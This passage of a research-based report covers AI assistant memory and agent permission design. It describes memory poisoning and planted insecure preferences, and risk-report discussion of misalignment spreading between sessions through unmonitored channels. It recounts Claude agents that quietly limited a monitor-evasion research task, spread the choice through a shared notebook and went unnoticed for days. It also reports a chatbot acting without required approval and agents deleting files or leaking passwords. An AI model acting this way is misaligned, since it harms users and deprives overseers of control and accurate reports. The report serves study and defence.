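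Memory systems outside the big chatbots may also increase sycophancy, according to *Recalling Too Well* (2026), which tested three widely used ones, Mem0, MemOS and Zep. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) treats the problem as over-reliance on a user's history, and tests whether an agent can ignore a memory, limit its influence or update it, as well as use it.

### Planted memories

Memory poisoning means getting false or harmful information into an assistant's memory so that it affects later behaviour. For example, an agent might read a false claim about a supplier on a web page and save it as a fact. This is a delayed form of prompt injection, and the delay makes it harder to trace because, by the time the agent acts on the note, the page is no longer in its context and the note looks like any other. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call such memory "silently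 authoritative" because the system reuses a passing interaction as if it were established knowledge. They caution that existing research doesn't establish how common this is in deployed systems.

*Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) provides some evidence that models scrutinize memories less than other text. The researchers gave ChatGPT and Gemini preferences for insecure coding practices, either as saved memories or as the same text in the user's prompt. The preferences raised the rate of vulnerable code by 11.0–15.3 percentage points when saved as memories and by 7.0–8.3 points when included in the prompt. When the preferences came from memory, the assistants also gave fewer security warnings and were less likely to mention the preferences, so users would have had less chance of noticing why the code was unsafe.

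Starting a new session doesn't clear content planted in saved memories, project files or a notebook that several agents share. Deleting the original note may not be enough either if the system has already merged it into a summary. Turning memory off removes one way for planted content to pass between sessions, but an agent with access to files can still write itself a note.

Developers can screen notes before saving them, but *MemPoison* (2026) found that filters that judge each note by itself struggle with content that becomes harmful only in combination with other notes or in a particular later situation. Stricter filters may also reject harmless but unusual memories. Recording where each note came from would help, since an agent could then treat a claim from a web page differently from an instruction the user typed.

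### What a forgetful assistant loses

A user who tells an assistant about a nut allergy in one session and asks for a recipe in the next may get one with almonds. If she corrects the address it uses for a client, it may go back to the wrong one the following day. (Forgetting between sessions also makes patterns of deliberate abuse harder to spot, which belongs to the later discussion of misuse.)

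Researchers have measured these losses much less thoroughly than the harm from memory. Most of the evidence concerns usefulness, as with the control questions in *PersistBench*, where a failure is often just an unhelpful reply. OpenAI's tests of safety summaries did measure the safety of replies. No study has yet counted both the injuries memory causes and those it prevents among the same users.

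People also improvise their own memory. Someone who is tired of explaining a project every morning can keep a text file of background and paste it into each new chat. This file is persistent memory too, but no software checks it for outdated facts, separates one client's information from another's or records where a line came from. If part of it came from a website or an earlier AI answer, the user may be pasting planted or mistaken content into each chat. The coding study suggests this could do harm, since insecure preferences in the user's own prompt still increased vulnerable code, although the assistants warned about it more often. Built-in memory should therefore often be compared with improvised memory, which may be worse.

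### Memory that people can read

What passes between sessions also matters to developers of the most capable models because a session that starts to behave dangerously might pass its plans, or the cause of its behaviour, to others. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 rates the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions as very low, partly because such spread is limited. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that a model would have the means to cause a catastrophe within a single context window. To go further, the model would have to reach other sessions through shared code, internal messages or similar channels. Employees or automated systems monitor these plain-text channels, so somebody would probably notice if a large amount of suspicious information reached hundreds of sessions over a few days.

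This argument depends on readable channels at least as much as on forgetting. It also applies mainly inside Anthropic. The report acknowledges that the company had no monitoring aimed at sabotage for outside users, beyond ordinary ways to report a problem. It also acknowledges that automatic monitoring of Claude Code within the company covered a sample of prompts, at least 10% for most users.

Anthropic's April 2026 report on a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, repeats the argument in a weaker form. The matching passage drops the claim about a single context window and acknowledges that models might exchange text that people can't interpret, or find channels that nobody monitors. Anthropic considered this remaining risk low because the model did not seem to use encoded reasoning during training.

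*Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, says that the documents Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and Meta published with recent models did not explicitly discuss dangerous behaviour spreading between sessions. Redwood Research largely agreed with Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview, but it expects the risk to grow as models become more capable and developers let them retain more, for example through memory in numerical form or learning that continues during use.

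These forms of memory would be much harder to audit than text. If a text file contains the line "the user prefers to skip security checks", a person can read it, ask where it came from and delete it. They can then repeat the request to see whether the behaviour changes, which is essentially what Pulipaka and colleagues did when they swapped memories. A lesson learned through training is spread across billions of weights, so there is no single line to delete, and testing its effect may require training the model again. Lin similarly places the safeguards for memory in explicit layers that people can audit.

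A readable file helps only if somebody reads it, though. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an essay about the company's August report, describes an experiment in which several Claude agents shared a notebook while looking for training data that seemed harmless to monitors but would make a model misbehave. One agent grew concerned that this amounted to evading safety monitoring, so it stopped looking for new techniques, only refined old ones, and recorded the decision in the notebook. Later agents followed its example. The automated scores looked normal, and it took three days for someone to wonder about the slow progress and open the notebook.

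The notebook spread the refusal, but it also let the researchers find out what had happened. Without a shared memory, each agent would have had to reach the decision independently. If the memory had been numerical, the researchers might have seen slow progress without learning the reason. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in the same August report. But the essay attributes that change mainly to uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, so the change isn't evidence about memory in particular.

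### Between remembering everything and nothing

Most of the harms above involve a note that reaches the wrong conversation or is kept after it stops being useful. Several designs address both problems while keeping some memory.

| Design | What it can prevent | What it can lose or miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recent-only memory | Old, unrelated material resurfacing | Standing instructions from months ago |
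| Separate memory for each project | Details crossing between clients or topics | Outdated notes within a project; facts needed in all of them |
| Expiry | Reliance on outdated facts | Old facts that still hold |
| Notes the user can see and edit | Errors the user would recognize | Anything the user doesn't check |
| Filtering at retrieval | Irrelevant notes reaching the model | Helpful notes that the filter rejects |

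Recent-only memory has the best direct evidence, since Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that its violation rates were low and fairly flat. It suits a help desk where most requests concern the past few days. It would be a poor choice for the user with the accountant, whose instruction would drop out of memory long before the audit ended.

Separating memory by project is a natural response to the examples of leakage. If a medical office's assistant kept a separate memory for each patient, it could not retrieve one patient's treatment notes while answering another. Neither of the two large studies tested this arrangement. It also would not prevent the case in which the assistant used an old ZIP code from memory despite a correction in the current email thread, because the old and corrected ZIP codes belonged to the same correspondence.

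Expiry dates are meant to stop an assistant from relying on outdated notes, but age is a crude guide to whether a note is still true. *MemRiskBench* (2026), a set of tests for memory failures, defines stale memory reliance as acting on an old value after a valid update has replaced it. By this definition, a ten-year-old note about an allergy is not stale if nothing has changed, while a delivery address saved yesterday may be stale if the user has since updated it. Software that replaces a note when the user corrects it should therefore do better than software that deletes everything after ninety days. A note can also state when it stops applying, such as "until the audit is over".

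Visible notes let users correct what the software wrote about them. Users could also catch a planted preference if the list is short enough to read and shows where each entry came from. But visible notes shouldn't be the only safeguard, because people may not read them. The agents' notebook went unread for three days, and most users have less reason to check than safety researchers do.

The trade-off between safety and usefulness is clearest when memories are filtered at retrieval. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a filter that admitted only memories whose similarity to the question exceeded a threshold. As they raised the threshold from 0% to 60%, leakage fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but failure on questions that needed memory rose from 20% to 97%. At 60%, the filter had more or less turned memory off. When a second model chose the memories instead, leakage fell only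 from 50% to 31%, but failure to use helpful memories rose only from 19% to 27%. Sycophancy hardly changed, perhaps because a user's opinion about a topic does look relevant to a question on that topic.

Instructions on how to use memories can reduce sycophancy, at least in some models. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated method to find a prompt that told the model to separate relevant from irrelevant memories and never to treat the user's beliefs as established truth. The prompt reduced sycophancy in GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but sycophancy stayed high in the other three models they tried.

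Al-Tawaha and colleagues instead built a monitor that checks the request and the retrieved notes before the model replies. It caught 97% of memory-induced violations in the medical stream and 98% in the registrar stream. The published scores imply that very roughly half of its alarms were false, and somewhat more in the registrar stream. That would be too many if each alarm interrupted a person, but it matters less if the software drops the suspicious notes or answers without memory, because a false alarm then usually just makes the reply less personal.

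Developers still need to find out how these measures work together. *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) offers a suitable method, applied there to 11 models. The method changes one memory step at a time, such as how much the agent writes down or how it resolves conflicting notes, and compares clean with poisoned memories while holding everything else fixed.

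For an email agent, the evidence favours treating standing instructions differently from background notes. The software could keep a short list of the user's standing instructions, noting where each came from and when it ends, and supply that list in every session. Other notes could stay within their project and be gradually discarded unless the user chose to keep them. The agent would then still have the accountant's rule in September, without bringing six months of other people's correspondence into every reply.

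## Does having to repeat instructions keep users in charge?

If an accountant gives an agent a rule in March and it still applies the rule in September, the agent is acting on a decision she made six months earlier. Had it forgotten the rule, she would have had to decide again, and she might have decided differently because the audit ended in June. Having to repeat instructions can therefore keep an agent's instructions and permissions close to what the user wants now.

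Having to repeat instructions keeps users in charge only if they repeat them completely and think about each request. Someone who explains the same job every morning may one day forget to mention the accountant, and the agent can't tell that anything is missing. Users with approval fatigue may also give the agent fresh permission for something they never really considered.

### How long an approval lasts

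Several arrangements fall between asking every time and never asking again. When Claude Code wants to run a project's tests, the user can approve that one run or choose "don't ask again". For a shell command like this one, choosing "don't ask again" usually saves a rule for all future sessions in the same project, according to Anthropic. For a file edit, the approval lasts only until the session ends.

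| Lifetime | Example | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Once | Approving one run of the tests | The run finishes |
| Session | Allowing file edits for the rest of a session | The session ends |
| Project | Always allowing the test command in one project | The user removes the rule |
| Permanent | Setting a chatbot's email tool to "always allow" | The user changes the setting |

What a long-lived permission allows can also change. Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow. But a command such as "npm test" runs whatever test script the project currently contains, so editing that script changes what the user has permitted.

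Users may also be wrong about when a permission ends. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on the user's computer, new sessions started without the folder access granted in earlier ones, but old sessions stayed in the app's history and regained their access when reopened. The researchers found no way to revoke this access permanently except through the operating system or by uninstalling the app.

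They also found that the Claude chatbot didn't always ask before using a tool set to "needs approval". In one case it created an email draft without asking and, when questioned, said it had inferred permission from the request. The inference may have been reasonable, but a user who chose that setting to make every decision themselves would not have known that the software had made one.

### A simulated day under three designs

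Yan compared case-by-case consent with standing rules among 113 US residents in August 2026. Participants supervised a scripted assistant that sorted an inbox and calendar, got its user to the airport and completed the trip plans. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for these tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages, posting publicly about the trip and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

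One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. For another group of 44, a model reviewed the actions beforehand. It let eight necessary actions run and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 wrote four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting, and accessing private information. Five routine actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

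| | Approve each action | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Standing rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than per-action approval's (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than model review's (3.2 to 25.8). Only the difference from per-action approval remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants completed most of the necessary actions in every group, so the groups that blocked more overreach didn't do so by refusing everything.

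The rules reduced the number of prompts by about seven per person, but writing them took time. Total time was 12.9 seconds lower than with per-action approval, and the confidence interval ran from 46 seconds less to 21 seconds more. Yan expects the saving to grow with longer use, because people write the rules only once.

People made all the blocking decisions in the model-review group, since the model had referred every case of overreach to them. The 53.9% therefore measures how well people did when a model chose what to show them. (Some automated reviewers block actions themselves, and their better results elsewhere belong to a later section.)

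Most of the standing rules left the decision until an action came up. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Each of the 35 participants faced seven cases of overreach, 245 in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. Participants had therefore approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead when prompted about them.

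The most cautious people may have seen fewer prompts because their "never" rules had already blocked the actions, which would raise the approval rate for the remaining prompts. But this can't explain the whole difference. Even if participants would have refused all 46 actions that never reached them as prompts, they would still have approved 133 of 245, or 54%, compared with 40% in the group that approved each action. The groups are small, so chance could explain part of the remaining gap. Writing rules may also have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study can't test that explanation. Participants reported similar levels of control under all three designs, so they didn't notice the weaker protection.

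Yan assigned the first participants at random but later recruited more people only for the standing-rules group, which complicates the comparison a little. In the randomized sample, which had just 16 people with standing rules, the difference between standing rules and per-action approval was slightly larger, at 25.0 points.

Overreach isn't always harmful. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and nearly everyone approved it. Excluding that call, the approval rates are 32% for per-action approval, 40% for model review and 61% for standing rules, so the ranking stays the same. But the scripted day involved no real money or private messages, and people might take more care with their own.

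### One rule and three purchases

Of the 35 people, 31 chose the rule "ask me before spending money". In the afternoon the assistant proposed a $35 ride to the airport, which the user had asked for, so approving it was right. It then proposed $12 travel insurance, which nobody had requested, and 19 of the 31 approved it. In the evening it proposed a $25 airport lounge pass, and again 19 approved. Of the 34 people who had to approve or reject each action separately, 12 bought the insurance and 11 bought the pass.

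The rule recorded a preference about who should decide. It produced three prompts and left the decision to a person in the middle of a busy day. Yan calls this a gap between preference and commitment, and argues that "ask" only looks like a cautious middle option between "allow" and "never".

Neither of the other options suited these three purchases. With "allow", the software would have bought the insurance and the pass, and with "never", it would have cancelled the ride. A spending limit wouldn't have helped either, because the ride was the most expensive of the three. A rule about purpose would have worked, such as "pay for rides I request, but don't buy extras", but the software then has to determine what counts as an extra. It also has to handle exceptions. In Claude Code, a deny rule overrides any narrower allow rule, so a user can't forbid a category and then allow one item in it.

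Broad categories only partly explain why participants were reluctant to commit to "allow" or "never". Both actions involving private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without preventing anything useful. Yet 23 people chose "ask", 10 chose "never" and 2 chose "allow", and 36 of the 70 attempts to read bank transactions or private messages went ahead. Participants didn't know what would come up that day, so it was sensible to choose "ask" and decide later.

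People also hesitated to turn clear opinions into rules. Before the task, participants had said how they would handle two examples in each category. In 22 cases they answered "never" to both or "automatically" to both, but they set the corresponding rule in only 11 of these.

When prompted, participants approved 24 of the 56 overreach actions that they had earlier said should never happen, and about half of the group did this at least once. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons, since a real request contains details that a general question lacks, and that would support the case for fresh consent. Others may have pressed "allow" without reconsidering, and the data don't separate the two groups.

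### Why past approvals are poor evidence

Software could use repeated approvals to find better rules. If a user always approves messages to one colleague, Yan suggests, the assistant could propose allowing messages to that colleague while still asking about new recipients. This rule would be narrower and easier to judge than "allow all messages". But the user may have approved the messages only out of fatigue, so the approvals may not show what the user wants.

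Eleven minutes is too short to show much of this. *Let the Agent Do It?* interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents in their daily work, then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% had become less careful over time and 20.6% approved requests by default. Another interviewee approved many requests without much thought when rushing to finish something, and one stopped caring once the requests became familiar.

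When someone clicks "allow" ten times in a row, the software records the same ten clicks whether they trust the agent, have stopped reading or are late for a deadline. The study therefore recommends that systems not treat repeated approval alone as a sign that the user wants the same decision made automatically in future. Of the respondents, 22.4% refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked every time.

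These are self-reports from volunteers, so they can't show what share of approvals is careless. The researchers suspect that the 33.6% is too low. *Keeping Context In Mind* (2017), a study of phone permissions, collected 1,272 decisions on apps' requests and found that some users decided differently in similar contexts, possibly because they too were sometimes careless. A system that learned from those decisions would also learn the mistakes.

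People can also approve things they consider unacceptable. In the practitioners' survey, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. In Yan's study, 17 of the 23 people who received a prompt about reading private messages approved it. The comparison is loose because the groups differ in background, but the 24 approvals of things that participants had marked "never" show the same inconsistency within individuals. A system that learned only from clicks could start allowing things those people had marked "never".

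Asking the user to confirm a proposed rule is safer than adopting it silently, although a tired user may confirm it anyway. The user also needs a way to undo the rule. Michael and Roesner found that only six of 21 research proposals for agent permissions clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Two others updated their policies based on the user's choices, with no way to prevent or reverse the updates.

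A refusal is equally hard to generalize. One practitioner turned down several of an agent's requests while debugging, and the agent then stopped asking and continued another way. He couldn't tell whether this respected the limits he had meant to set. A plain "no" could mean "don't open my password file", which forbids one action, or "don't do anything that needs my password", which forbids an approach. Claude Code lets users attach a reason when they refuse, and the agent receives it before continuing. If they refuse in the main conversation without giving a reason, the agent stops.

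### Instructions kept in a file

Users of coding agents can avoid repeating instructions by writing them in a file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that the agent reads at the start of every session. *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes these files as a long-term memory that saves developers from explaining the same rules again. Anthropic recommends that users add an instruction when they repeat a correction from the last session. Claude Code also rereads the project's main file after compaction, so the instructions in it survive.

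The file reduces omissions, but it doesn't guarantee that agents will follow the instructions. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked instructions from real projects against the code changes that agents later made. They wrote automatic tests for instructions that leave visible traces. Of the 2,053 instructions with at least one relevant change to check, agents followed 54.4% every time, 8.3% some of the time and 37.3% never.

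That sharp split is partly due to thin evidence. Half the instructions had three or fewer relevant changes, and about a quarter had exactly one, which can only produce a score of 0% or 100%. A manual check of 94 tests found that about 71% measured the instruction correctly, and the errors in the rest could make agents look better or worse. The study also couldn't cover instructions such as "run the linter" (a program that checks code for errors), which leave no trace in the files. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but users can't assume that an agent will follow an instruction just because they wrote it down.

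Obeying an instruction file causes problems when the file is out of date. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects whose instruction files asked for one convention while the existing code used another. They asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to add a feature to each. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the projects' original tests failed in 17 of those.

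A developer who had to explain the project again might well have described the current code. But Xu and Wu found a remedy that takes less effort, a sentence in the user's own instruction file telling the agent to follow existing code when it conflicted with the documentation and to report every inconsistency. With that sentence, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and neither agent rewrote existing code.

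This remedy would be risky for an email agent. Xu and Wu think agents follow the stale file because developers train models to rank instructions above anything a tool returns, which also protects the models against prompt injection. A project's code usually comes from colleagues, but an inbox is full of text from strangers, so an email agent that let incoming messages override its instructions would be easier to attack. When a message conflicts with the agent's instructions, the agent should report the conflict and let the user decide.

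Developers don't reliably maintain these files. Xu and Wu cite a count from 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed after they were created. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) summarizes research in which four in five instruction sets had changed, so practice evidently varies. It also reports that developers mostly edit rules to correct the agent's mistakes, usually by adding prohibitions, and that 74% of directives come with no reason. A later reader will struggle to tell whether an unexplained prohibition still applies. Deleting it feels risky, so the file grows. Anthropic warns that agents follow files less well when they are longer than about 200 lines.

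### Permissions that expire

Phones provide a longer record of how permissions hold up over time. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues recorded how apps used their permissions on 36 people's phones. At least 80% of the participants would have preferred to block at least one request for protected data, and overall they considered more than a third of the requests invasive. The apps technically had permission, but people objected when they saw how the apps used it.

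Android has since added shorter-lived permissions. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) lists permissions that last for one use or only while the app is in use, and the option to revoke permissions after installation. Since Android 11, the system has also reset an app's permissions if nobody opens it for a few months. Visontay and Jiang (2021) announced in *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices* that Google would extend this to older phones from December 2021. Their reason was that people with dozens of apps find it hard to keep track of the permissions they have granted.

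The announcement gave no figures on how much harm the reset prevents, so the main argument for it is that it interrupts almost nobody. According to 9to5Google, an app must go unused for at least three months before the reset applies. The reset therefore does nothing about an app that people open every week. An agent that tidies a mailbox every morning would never go unused long enough to trigger a reset, however outdated its permissions were.

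An app's permissions can also grow while it is in use. Android sorts permissions into groups, and once a user has approved one permission, an update can add others from the same group without a prompt. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) examined 2,244,575 apps with more than one version and found that 381,026 of them (17%) had gained permissions this way. The researchers also built a small tool that recorded 23 such expansions on one phone over 96 days, which shows that a system could tell users about them.

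Fixed deadlines are a crude way to limit an agent's permissions. If every permission lapsed on Monday, the user would face a batch of familiar requests each week and would soon learn to approve them all. Linking expiry to the reason for the permission would cause fewer interruptions. Access to a folder, for example, could end with the task that needed it. The agent could also ask again when a permission changes, because the user would then have something new to decide. For example, an update might let a tool that could only read mail delete it as well.

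## Do people catch dangerous actions when an assistant asks permission?

Asking users for permission helps only if they notice when something is wrong. In the largest experiment so far, only about one person in seven refused a clearly dangerous command. People do much better when they expect threats and see them often, but in ordinary work most requests are harmless, and many users have turned them off.

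### One dangerous command per session

The experiment comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that an automated reviewer would replace permission prompts as the default for most individual and team subscribers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew it was an evaluation but weren't told which behaviour was being tested. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

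The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Anthropic also reported that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused six that the reviewer allowed.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
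| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the reviewer alone. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only 5.2% of those that it missed (6 of 116). If the two sets of mistakes were unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, so some commands were probably hard for both to catch.

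This calculation applies to people who see every prompt. Yan's participants blocked slightly less overreach when a model chose which actions to show them than when they had to decide on every action, even though people might read more carefully when they see only a few doubtful commands.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Claude Code users refuse about 3% of all permission prompts, including harmless ones, so the testers' 5% may reflect little recognition of danger. Anthropic did not publish how often the testers refused harmless prompts, which we would need to know to check this.

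Anthropic also did not say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session. If it didn't, the testers who saw it late may have differed from the others. For example, people who click quickly might get through more prompts. Some of the decline could then come from differences between testers rather than from fatigue. (Research on security warnings, the subject of the next section, has studied the effect of repetition more directly.)

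### Would people take more care with their own work?

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a deleted folder would not have harmed them. Real users may be more careful. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 30.8% of practitioners said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Most (76.6%) said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. But these are self-reports, and 47.7% also said they read permission requests carefully.

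Other features of the experiment should have made the task easier, since the testers knew they were being evaluated and the command was clearly dangerous. Real overreach can look like part of the job. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident, adapted from the company's internal log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a codebase). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only the local copies. A person could easily read that command and approve it.

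Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so it is unclear from the study whether a few people read every prompt or most people read one occasionally. If the 13.6% were mainly consistent readers, removing their prompts could make them less safe. Anthropic acknowledged in March 2026 that its reviewer was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. In August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

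Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since users who don't have to answer prompts can leave the agent running for longer. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) accepted that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. But he pointed out that the reviewer still missed 11% of the commands, and he asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. The chart he reproduced calls the participants "paid developers", while the main text calls them "professional testers". Anthropic doesn't report how much programming experience they had.

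### When threats are common

Dangerous commands were rare in Anthropic's study, and the testers had no particular reason to expect one. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, reports results from a browser game he built, in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. In the game, by contrast, about 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew to look for them. Over more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, the average player caught about two-thirds of the threats.

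Yan's participants, who also saw many bad requests, blocked 60% of the overreach when they decided on every action. The three studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to how common the threats were. But the game's players could recognize many dangerous commands when they were looking for them, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain all the failures in Anthropic's study.

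The players' vigilance also caused false alarms. They caught every threat in 35.2% of plays, but in only 20.8% did they also block no more than one in five safe commands. They blocked one routine command, which clears out old build files, 45% of the time. In real work, that many refusals would keep interrupting the agent, and the user might turn the prompts off. The game may also overstate how well people do, because the statistics count plays rather than people, and returning players could have learned some of the answers.

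### Skilled and careful users

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) report in *Looks Fine to Me* that programming skill helps people find mistakes in an agent's work. They gave 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks didn't reveal. Participants had been told that passing these checks did not guarantee correct code, yet they found and fixed only 28 of the 71 defects with a usable result (39%).

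Beginners fixed 17% of these hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, so the exact percentages are uncertain. People who often used AI agents were not measurably better at checking the agents' work.

In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had caught it, as they averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. A developer who has to answer dozens of permission prompts can't spend nearly that long on each one.

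A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came immediately after one whose checks had failed, but in only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, and the tasks varied in difficulty, so this is weak evidence about how quickly attention fades.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) observed 20 professionals as they used the same agent for a data-science hiring assessment. Those who delegated more finished more of the assessment but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often divided the work into parts and closely checked the agent's output, so they completed less of the assessment.

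Both studies tested how people check completed work, not whether they approve dangerous commands, but they suggest that Anthropic's average could hide large differences between users. A useful next experiment would plant several harmless imitations of dangerous commands in the normal projects of experienced developers who had agreed in advance to occasional tests.

### What a 97% approval rate means

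Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts in March 2026 and 97% in August. Anthropic argues that such a high rate suggests many users are clicking through reflexively, although it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The approval rate can't distinguish attentive users from inattentive ones. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. One user refuses all ten, along with 20 harmless requests she would rather handle differently. Another refuses 30 requests at random and approves nearly all of the dangerous ones. Both approve 97% of requests. The rise from 93% to 97% could likewise mean that users had become less careful or that the agent was making fewer bad requests.

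Users can also supervise an agent without answering prompts. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic data in which experienced Claude Code users let the agent do more without manual approval. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every action in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong. This could work well for an edit that the user can reverse, but interrupting an agent after it has leaked a password doesn't undo the leak.

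Data on actual harm are more informative than approval rates. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database would count as serious harm. The agent took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer.

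These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is overall. Users could also choose their permission mode, and those who kept manual approval may have worked on riskier projects. The comparison still supports the experiment in one respect, because manual approval had not prevented serious harm in real projects either.

### How users avoid the prompts

Many people have turned off at least some of the permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created a rule that let it run certain shell commands without asking. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any shell command, while another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python. Interpreter rules give the agent almost as much freedom as allowing any command, even though they look narrower, because an interpreter runs whatever program the agent writes.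 The share of users with a rule that skips prompts was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either turned on bypass mode, which skips permission prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure overstates how many people have given up on prompts, because someone who clicks "don't ask again" for a harmless command may be saving their attention for more serious requests.

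The clearest sign that users avoid permission prompts is that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. If users in the other sessions caught dangerous commands at the testers' rate of 13.6%, and such commands were equally common in both kinds of session, prompts would stop about 10% of them overall. Allow-rules would lower that share further. But a sandbox may protect some of the people who use bypass mode.

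Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described why they avoid permission prompts. One found reading and approving every request exhausting. Another said the prompts defeated the purpose of working faster because "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and sometimes bypassed them straight away.

### When agents damage files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines what can happen when these protections fail, using 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. ("YOLO mode" means running an agent without approval prompts.) The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026; 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 identified a weakness without demonstrating an effect.

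Agents had overwritten source code, erased home directories and leaked passwords. Where the researchers could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% of the harmful cases and demonstrated attacks caused permanent damage, such as the loss of personal files without a backup. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair. In cases with known timing, users usually noticed the harm immediately, but in 10% they found out later, and in 8% they remained unaware.

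Problems with user review were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. A few reports involved both problems. One person turned off delete protection in the coding tool Cursor so that its agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

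Public reports can't show how often permission prompts work, because someone who refuses a bad command and carries on has little reason to report it. Mistakes by the model were a factor in 168 reports, and shortcomings in the software around it were a factor in 218, so most of the blame in these reports doesn't fall on users.

Uninformative prompts are a problem even for someone who reads every word. Like "npm test", the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine but can run any code, so the user would have to read and understand the file to know what it does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, found that most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, which it describes as the least informative form of approval.

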